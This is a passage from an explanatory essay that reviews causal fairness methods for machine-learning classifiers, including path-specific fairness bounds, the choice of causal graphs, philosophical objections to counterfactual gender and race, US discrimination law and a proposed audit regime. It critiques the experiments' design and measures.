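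When Chikahara and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 2 on the Adult data, the bound on PIU dropped to nearly zero and accuracy fell more sharply than under the mean constraint, as expected from the formula for G. A bound of 0.1 requires α to be at most 5% or at least 95%. Because three quarters of the labels are negative, predicting a low income for nearly every woman reduces accuracy less than predicting a high income for nearly every woman.

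The thesis repeats the experiments with 20 random splits into training and test data. It also reports the AUC. The results for neural networks are below. The last row, which is not in the thesis, follows from the class proportions that it gives:

| Method | Simulated hiring | German credit | Adult | Adult, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the PIU bound | 80.1% | 74.0% | 75.4% | 0.62 |
| Mean constraint | 84.5% | 71.9% | 80.3% | 0.70 |
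| PSCF | 75.3% | 75.1% | 74.2% | 0.64 |
| No constraint | 88.0% | 77.1% | 83.2% | 0.80 |
| Features removed | 76.6% | 71.1% | 74.8% | 0.60 |
| Always the more common class | 53% | 70% | 75% | 0.50 |

With an AUC of 0.62, the penalized classifier still ranked people somewhat better than chance, but its decisions were hardly more accurate than a constant prediction. For German credit, the penalized classifier kept about four of the seven points of accuracy by which the unconstrained network beat the constant prediction. That difference is uncertain because each test set had only 100 people and accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across splits.

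The thesis adds an experiment on COMPAS data, in which the classifier predicts reoffending and the unfair pathways are the direct one from race and the one through the COMPAS score. The unconstrained network was 67.6% accurate, with a mean unfair effect of −0.195 and a PIU bound of 0.886. The penalty reduced accuracy to 63.1% and the bound to between 0.20 and 0.26. Accuracy was 58.8% when Chikahara removed the features instead, and 53% for a constant prediction. If α and β are equal, the penalised classifier predicts reoffending for either 5% to 7% or 93% to 95% of people in both settings, whereas 47% reoffended in the data. The thesis also used these data to test an extension to uncertain causal graphs.

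Nobody can measure PIU itself on real data, only the bound. With the mean constraint, the bound remained large on the German and Adult data, and Chikahara and colleagues treat this in the 2021 paper as casting serious doubt on the constraint's fairness. The thesis is more careful and correctly says that a large bound does not necessarily mean the predictions are unfair to anyone. The bound is also large for a classifier that ignores gender and everything gender affects, unless that classifier gives nearly everyone the same answer.

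### The simulated hiring data

Only simulation can show how much unfairness the penalty removes, because computing both potential outcomes requires knowing the true equations. Chikahara and colleagues simulated 5,000 applicants for training and 1,000 for testing, and repeated this ten times. They report that the penalty brought PIU close to zero, while the mean constraint brought only the mean unfair effect close to zero.

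Chikahara and colleagues also trained an "oracle" that penalizes the true PIU, with the same λ. Its PIU was 2.63%, compared with 5.04% for the penalty on the bound. The switch would therefore change the decisions of about three applicants in 100 under the oracle and five in 100 under the bound penalty, which is the one an employer could use in practice. In the thesis, the figures are 3.15% and 6.04%, with accuracies of 79.2% and 80.1%. They conclude that the bound is an effective substitute. Its PIU was close to the oracle's in absolute terms, but about twice as large. Using the same λ for both doesn't show which is better, because the two penalties have different sizes and slopes. A comparison across many values of λ would show whether the oracle can be more accurate at the same PIU.

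The simulation is also an easy case, because being a man adds exactly one child and three points of strength for everyone. As shown earlier, a logistic classifier with w_A = −w_D then has no unfair effect on anybody, and the employer can find it without a bound or a penalty. The experiments do not include this classifier as a benchmark. They also omit the hard case, in which people with the same record would have had different numbers of children if they had been the other sex.

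The constant shift also undermines Chikahara and colleagues' explanation for PSCF's unfairness in the simulation. They attribute it to the noise, which multiplies Q instead of being added, as PSCF assumes. But at every level of qualification, men have on average exactly one more child than women. An additive noise model would subtract one child from each man's record, which is the correct adjustment even though the model's noise assumption is wrong.

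Something else must have gone wrong, and Chikahara and colleagues' description of how they ran PSCF suggests two possible causes. First, they compute a man's D(0) by drawing the latent variable from its distribution in the whole population. Chiappa and Gillam infer it from the man's own record, so the corrected number of children is specific to him. Second, Chikahara and colleagues average only five draws, where the original method used several hundred. Moreover, they measure PSCF's unfairness by comparing its predictions under the fitted equations with its predictions under the true ones. That measures how well PSCF approximated the equations (plus some sampling noise), not the effect of switching gender.

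In a second simulation, with additive noise, PSCF and the penalty method were both 72.5% accurate. The unconstrained network was 80.0% accurate but had a much higher PIU.

Another problem is that one of the four measures of unfairness does not match its description. The paper describes it as the standard deviation of the conditional mean unfair effects, meant to show how unfair effects vary from one record to another. According to the appendix, the researchers group applicants with identical records and compute the share of each group whose two outcomes differ. This share is not the conditional mean unfair effect, because it counts gains and losses alike instead of subtracting one from the other. If half the people in a group gain an offer and half lose one, the conditional mean is 0 but the share is 1.

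The standard deviation of these shares can also be misleading. The odd-even lottery changes everybody's decision, so the share is 1 in every group and the standard deviation is 0, the same as for a perfectly fair classifier. In the simulated data, strength is a continuous number, so unless the researchers rounded it, nearly every group contains only one person and has a share of 0 or 1. The standard deviation is then close to √(PIU·(1 − PIU)), so it adds almost no information beyond PIU. The experiments therefore never directly measured whether the criterion holds. A PIU of 5% means that the average size of the conditional mean unfair effect across records is at most 5%, but individual records can still have large effects.

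The simulated data also violate the method's overlap assumption, which requires both women and men at every combination of the other features. The equation for strength is M = 3A + 0.4·Q·U_M, with U_M between 0.1 and 3, so an applicant with Q = 2 has a strength between 0.08 and 2.4 as a woman and between 3.08 and 5.4 as a man. The women's and men's ranges are also separate for every other Q from −2 to 2, an interval that covers more than a third of the applicants. With correct weights, men at these values of Q have no effect on the estimate of β, and the classifier can accept all of them without increasing the penalty. This may partly explain why the penalized network kept most of its advantage over a constant prediction on the simulated data (about 27 of 35 points in the thesis's version) but almost none of it on the Adult data.

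It also makes the estimated bound invalid in this simulation. The true β includes the decisions that these applicants would get with a man's gender and a woman's strength, but the estimate leaves them out. The measured PIU of about 5% does not have this flaw because it comes from the true equations.

### Hidden common causes

If a hidden cause makes it impossible to estimate α and β, there may still be limits on them. Let l_α and u_α be the lower and upper limits on α, and l_β and u_β those on β. Chikahara and colleagues then replace the penalty with

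u_β·(1 − l_α) + (1 − l_β)·u_α

This is at least as large as G for any α and β within the limits, so twice its value is still an upper bound on PIU. The limits come from earlier work on mediation and apply when the mediator takes discrete values. They contain minima and maxima, whose slopes can jump, which makes it harder to guarantee that training converges.

The test used simulated data in which a hidden cause H affects both a feature R and the past decisions. A affects R, and A and R both affect a mediator M. In the thesis's version, accuracy was 85.1% with the extended penalty, 86.0% with the original penalty and 89.1% with no constraint. The extended penalty brought PIU closer to zero than the original penalty did.

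However, the only unfair pathway in this test was A → Y, so the employer does not need limits. It can run the classifier on each record with A = 0, then run it again with A = 1, keeping R and M the same. The share of these records whose decision changes is the PIU, because A is independent of everything else that is random in the simulation. The employer does not need to know H, since the classifier never receives it.

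The published limits also seem to apply to a different effect. They average over the values of R among people with A = 1, so they include the influence along A → R → Y, which the example does not count as unfair. Withholding A from the classifier would have removed the unfair effect, with an accuracy of 83.8%. The extension was 1.3 percentage points more accurate but left some unfairness in place.

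## Choosing the graph and the unfair pathways

Every method described so far requires someone to supply a causal graph and a list of unfair pathways. Small changes to either can change what the classifier must do, sometimes a great deal.

### One label, one arrow

With the same data and graph, the required gender weight depends on which pathways the employer considers unfair. For example, a logistic classifier that copies the simulated hiring managers has a weight of 1 on children (D) and 1 on strength (M). In that simulation, being a man adds one child and three points of strength. If A → Y and A → D → Y are unfair, the gender weight must be −1. If the employer decides that the pathway through children is fair, the weight must be 0. If it considers all three pathways unfair, including the one through strength, the condition becomes w_A + w_D + 3·w_M = 0 and the weight must be −4.

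The choice of arrows matters as much as the choice of labels. An arrow from gender to qualification would add three pathways (A → Q → Y, A → Q → D → Y and A → Q → M → Y), and someone would have to label each one. It would also undermine every estimate that compares equally qualified women and men, because a woman might have had a different qualification if she had been a man. The employer can check its data for this arrow, because the hiring graph, which omits it, implies that gender and qualification are unrelated. The graph also implies that children and strength are unrelated among people of the same gender and qualification, which the data could also contradict.

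Suppose the second claim fails, so that either children affect strength or strength affects the number of children. The data may not show which. Treat the number of children as continuous, and let U_D and U_M be independent Gaussian noise with variances 1 and 0.25:

D = A + 0.5Q + U_D

M = 3A + 0.5Q − 0.5D + U_M

These equations, with the arrow reversed, produce exactly the same distribution of data:

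M = 2.5A + 0.25Q + V_M

D = 3.5A + 0.75Q − M + V_D

Here V_M and V_D are independent Gaussian noise, each with variance 0.5. Under both models, men have one more child on average than equally qualified women. In the second, though, being a man adds 3.5 children directly and takes away 2.5 through strength. The condition on a logistic classifier depends on the direction of the arrow and on the label of the pathway it creates:

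| Direction | New pathway | Label | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children affect strength | A → D → M → Y | Fair | w_A + w_D = 0 |
| Children affect strength | A → D → M → Y | Unfair | w_A + w_D − 0.5·w_M = 0 |
| Strength affects children | A → M → D → Y | Fair | w_A + 3.5·w_D = 0 |
| Strength affects children | A → M → D → Y | Unfair | w_A + w_D = 0 |

If the classifier deducts one point per child, it must add one point for being a man in the first row and 3.5 points in the third. More records of the same kind would not help the employer choose.

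### Several candidate graphs

An employer that cannot settle on one graph can compute a fairness penalty under each candidate and use either the sum of the penalties or the largest one in training. Chikahara and colleagues' bound on PIU suits this approach because the graph affects the bound only through the two estimated chances of an offer. The same researchers published an extension for uncertain graphs in 2022. On simulated data, it performed about as well as the original method with the true graph, and better than the original method with a wrong one.

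Hedging restricts the classifier more when the candidate graphs disagree more. A classifier that satisfies both the first and third rows of the table must have w_A = w_D = 0, so it cannot use the number of children at all. If the true graph is not among the candidates, satisfying all of them does not guarantee fairness under the true graph.

*Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from what an algorithm can learn about the graph by testing which variables are independent of which others. The result is usually a class of graphs that imply the same independences. A partially directed graph represents the whole class, with an arrow where the direction is the same in every graph and a plain line where it differs. Background knowledge, such as "gender affects strength", can turn some lines into arrows, and those arrows may determine the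 direction of other lines. In the example above, the algorithm would recover every arrow except the one between D and M, which would remain a line.

Their simplest fair predictor uses only features that the sensitive feature definitely does not affect, plus "admissible" ones such as strength in a construction job. To regain accuracy, they let the classifier use everything and add a penalty:

λ · | P(Ŷ = 1 if A = 0 and M = m) − P(Ŷ = 1 if A = 1 and M = m) |

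Ŷ is the prediction, and both probabilities describe an intervention that sets gender and strength for the whole population. Zuo and colleagues prove that adding Ŷ to a partially directed graph, with an arrow from every feature to Ŷ, gives another valid graph of the same type. Existing theorems show when that graph determines the two probabilities. It does not determine them if the edge between D and M is undirected, because setting everyone's strength would change their number of children if the edge pointed one way but not the other.

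The method doesn't enforce the path-specific criterion, even when the graph is fully known. Zuo and colleagues defined fairness using interventions because counterfactual definitions require more knowledge, sometimes even the full structural model. In the hiring file where half the women and half the men have children, a classifier that favours applicants with children passes their test, no matter how large its unfair effects on individual women are. The method also assumes there are no hidden common causes.

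### How much influence a fair pathway may carry

No algorithm can learn from data which pathways are unfair. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, say that societal consensus and legal requirements usually determine this. They use the American legal concept of business necessity, which can justify a practice that disadvantages a protected group if the practice is relevant to the job. Someone at the company still has to decide which arrows in the graph business necessity justifies, and a court may disagree years later.

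The criterion doesn't limit how strongly a fair pathway may affect decisions, and an employer can exploit this. For example, the strength test at the Dial meat-packing plant was harder than the job. A classifier that copied this test but ignored gender and children would satisfy the criterion.

Plečko and Bareinboim would close this gap. Along an unfair pathway the effect of the sensitive feature on the prediction must be zero, as in earlier work. Along a permitted one it must equal the effect on the real outcome:

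effect of A on Ŷ along the pathway = effect of A on the outcome along the same pathway

If strength makes men 20 percentage points more likely than women to do the job well, it should make them 20 points more likely to get a favourable prediction, not 57 or more as in the Dial test.

The rule also connects two standards that usually conflict. Demographic parity requires predictions to contain no information about gender. Predictive parity requires them to capture all the information gender carries about the outcome, so that women and men with the same prediction have the same average outcome. A predictor can satisfy both only in degenerate cases, such as when the outcome is unrelated to gender. In Plečko and Bareinboim's account, permitting no pathways leads to demographic parity, permitting all of them leads to predictive parity, and other choices fall between the two.

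This improves on leaving fair pathways unconstrained, provided the employer has measured the right outcome. If the file records past hiring decisions instead of performance, the rule would reproduce any excessive weight the managers gave to strength. Requiring equality is also stricter than necessary. An employer that ignored strength and trained its weaker recruits would break the rule, though those recruits would seem to have little to complain about. A cap on the effect would deal with the Dial test and still allow this policy.

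### Protecting people instead of pathways

Another approach limits which people the requirement covers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Fairness on Principal Stratum* that a college should not treat applicants with a leg disability differently, but a team selecting runners may. Their principal counterfactual fairness requires equal decisions only for individuals whose outcome the protected attribute does not affect. In hiring, if the outcome is whether a person can do the job, the requirement covers people who could do it both as a woman and as a man, and people who could not do it as either.

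This version rules out the Dial test. A woman who can lift the rods could presumably lift them as a man too, so the requirement applies to her. If the test rejects her but would have passed her as a man, the employer has violated the requirement, even though sex affects the result only through strength.

However, it does not cover a woman who falls just short of what the job needs but would have met the requirement as a man. The employer could reject her and hire equally weak men, and the path-specific criterion would count this as unfair.

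No one can observe who the requirement covers either, because that depends on a person's outcome under both genders. If 40% of people could do the job as women and 70% could as men, the share whose ability gender doesn't affect is between 10% and 70%. It is 70% if being a man makes no one less able. Li and colleagues therefore derive statistical bounds to examine whether an algorithm meets the requirement. They also propose a correction that runs after training and changes as few individual decisions as possible.

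Principal fairness has a similar name but is a different idea. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) groups people by how the decision would affect them, for instance whether a defendant would reoffend if released and if detained, and forbids discrimination within each group. This criterion has the same difficulty with joint distributions, and *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) shows that, in general, it cannot be evaluated even with unlimited data.

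### Can gender be switched?

Everything above assumes that "the same person with a different gender" makes sense. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that causal graphs get this wrong. They dispute modularity, the assumption that one can change any one mechanism in a graph without changing the others. Path-specific effects depend on modularity because they switch gender along only some arrows.

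Hu and Kohler-Hausmann first argue that attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility partly constitute being Catholic, as hydrogen and oxygen constitute water. A cause must be distinct from its effect, so a graph should not have arrows from "Catholic" to either of them. Such arrows would imply that all Catholics could move to Saturday services at a temple without changing what "Catholic" means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex. In their view, the fact that more men than women apply to mathematics departments is one of the social facts that make up what being a man or a woman means.

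One objection to isolating the direct effect of sex on admission is that doing so leaves out what makes that effect wrong. An admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes is being irrational, and perhaps unkind, but we don't call it discrimination in the same serious sense, because earlobes don't affect how people are treated elsewhere in society. Sex does, and the graph draws those other patterns as separate arrows.

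The hiring example is open to this objection. An employer who marks down mothers is usually acting on what people expect of mothers, and people expect something different of fathers with the same number of children, so it is doubtful that A → Y and A → D → Y are separate mechanisms.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, make a related argument about counterfactuals that change a person's race. If race does not exist, as sceptics hold, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of history and power, it is at best unclear what it means to change it for one person while the rest of the world stays the same. The method fits most easily with the view that race is a biological trait, which they reject as scientifically outdated. They add that a counterfactual requires choosing which alternative world is most similar to ours,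 and that people will choose differently.

*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard* (2023) makes that choice concrete. Jamal is a Black student with a 3.7 grade average at a predominantly Black high school. His white counterpart, Greg, might have:

- a 3.7 at the same school;
- a 3.9 there, after adjusting for the school's racial gap in grades;
- a 3.82 at the mostly white school nearby, after adjusting for the national gap.

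An employer's decision could be fair to Jamal by comparison with one Greg and unfair by comparison with another.

Defenders have two main replies. The first, from Pearl, is that we can reason about an intervention without being physically able to carry it out. This answers critics who demand a feasible experiment, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is about meaning. They give the example of removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves hydroxide, whose properties can't be inferred from those of water.

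The other reply, from Kusner and colleagues, is to treat perceived race as the cause, since experimenters can change what a decision-maker perceives. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that there is no agreed perception of race either. This answer seems weak for a classifier, because its input for gender is a column containing 0 or 1, and anyone can change the entry and run the program again.

But the reply works only for A → Y, which the employer could have removed by deleting the column for A. What an employer perceives today cannot have changed how many children an applicant had ten years ago, so the reply gives D(0) and D(1) no meaning. For the pathway through children, the objection makes the coupling problem worse. The joint distribution of D(0) and D(1) is unobserved, and there may not even be a fact about how many children this woman would have had as a man until someone specifies what "as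 a man" includes.

Kasirzadeh and Smart propose disclosure rather than a ban. They want designers to state what they take the category to be, whom they consulted, which alternative worlds they compare and what harm the choice could do. An employer could reasonably publish those answers next to its graph.

### Gender as an input, in law

Withholding gender from an algorithm, which *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes as having "considerable intuitive appeal", can conflict with the criterion. A classifier that uses an applicant's number of children may need a gender weight to compensate, in which case the employer needs to know each applicant's gender when making the decision.

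Adjusting scores by sex is legally risky in the United States. Plečko and Bareinboim describe disparate treatment, one of the two main doctrines of discrimination, as prohibiting the use of the protected attribute in the decision process. The other, disparate impact, concerns neutral-looking practices with unequal results, which may be justified by business necessity. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, makes it unlawful for sex to be "a motivating factor for any employment practice", even if other factors also motivated the practice. It also forbids employers to adjust the results of employment-related tests on the basis of sex, and code that takes 0.8 points off every man's score looks much like such an adjustment.

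An employer could argue that the adjustment removes an influence of gender instead of adding one, and this argument is mathematically sound under the assumed equations. In court, however, the employer would be defending an explicit use of sex by relying on D(0), which can't be observed, and on a model that the other side's expert could replace with one that fits equally well. The adjustment can also be embarrassing, because if the classifier deducts points for having children, compensating for this means adding points for being a man.

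Meeting the criterion doesn't establish compliance either. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note that Pearl's direct effect is at best an incomplete account of Title VII, citing the motivating-factor clause. In the first worked example, the man received two points for his gender, yet his unfair effect was zero because he was rejected in both potential outcomes. A rule about what motivated a decision can prohibit awarding those points even if they didn't change the outcome.

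For an American employer, dropping both gender and children is therefore the safer course, despite the loss of accuracy.

### Evidence for regulators

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, want institutions to commit to their causal assumptions before anyone complains. Their proposal is designed with laws such as the EU AI Act in mind, which provides for conformity assessments of high-risk systems. A lender or employer would publish a dated graph with every pathway marked as admissible or inadmissible. Each decision would come with a signed record containing a digital fingerprint of that graph, stored so that later tampering could be detected.

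The institution would also report a Causal Harm Rate, the share of people whose decision changes when the sensitive feature switches along the inadmissible pathways. This is PIU with the person's own gender as the baseline. Kareem and Çeliktaş tested it on 10,000 synthetic credit applicants whose overall characteristics matched banking statistics from Palestine, with a compliance threshold of 0.05:

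| Bias built into the data | Causal Harm Rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.012 |
| Through admissible features only | 0.000 |
| Direct penalty for gender | 0.430 |
| Penalty for being over 55, as a proxy | 0.386 |

The first three results are what one would hope for. The last is puzzling because gender has no effect on age in the published equations. Switching an applicant's gender would not change the age penalty, so a rate based on gender should be close to zero.

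On the German credit data, the rate for the direct effect of sex was 0.204, while the gap in approval rates was 0.087. Kareem and Çeliktaş conclude that ordinary measures understate the harm. But part of the difference is arithmetic, because the rate adds gains and losses together, while in the gap they offset each other.

Another experiment used a wrong graph. Leaving out the arrow A → Y in the case of direct discrimination reduced the measured harm from 0.430 to 0.012, and the audit found nothing. Adding an unnecessary arrow barely changed the result (0.445). An institution that wanted a clean report could therefore get one by omitting an arrow. A regulator can easily catch the omission of A → Y by checking whether the model receives gender, but a missing arrow from gender to some other feature is much harder to spot.

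The proposal includes a sensitivity analysis for hidden common causes. The auditor adds an artificial hidden cause at four strengths, from 0 to 1.5, and refits the equations and recomputes the rate each time. In the direct discrimination case, the lower end of the 95% interval was still about 0.21 at the greatest strength, well above the threshold. The analysis is more informative than a single number, but it varies only the hidden cause and keeps the labels, the arrows and the assumed coupling fixed.

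The choices of graph and unfair pathways are at least as uncertain. Two experts independently proposed the arrows into the decision and labelled them. Their agreement was 0.81 on whether an arrow existed and 0.74 on whether it was admissible, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then settled their differences, and the final graph doesn't record where they had disagreed. A regulator could ask for the harm rate under each expert's original version.
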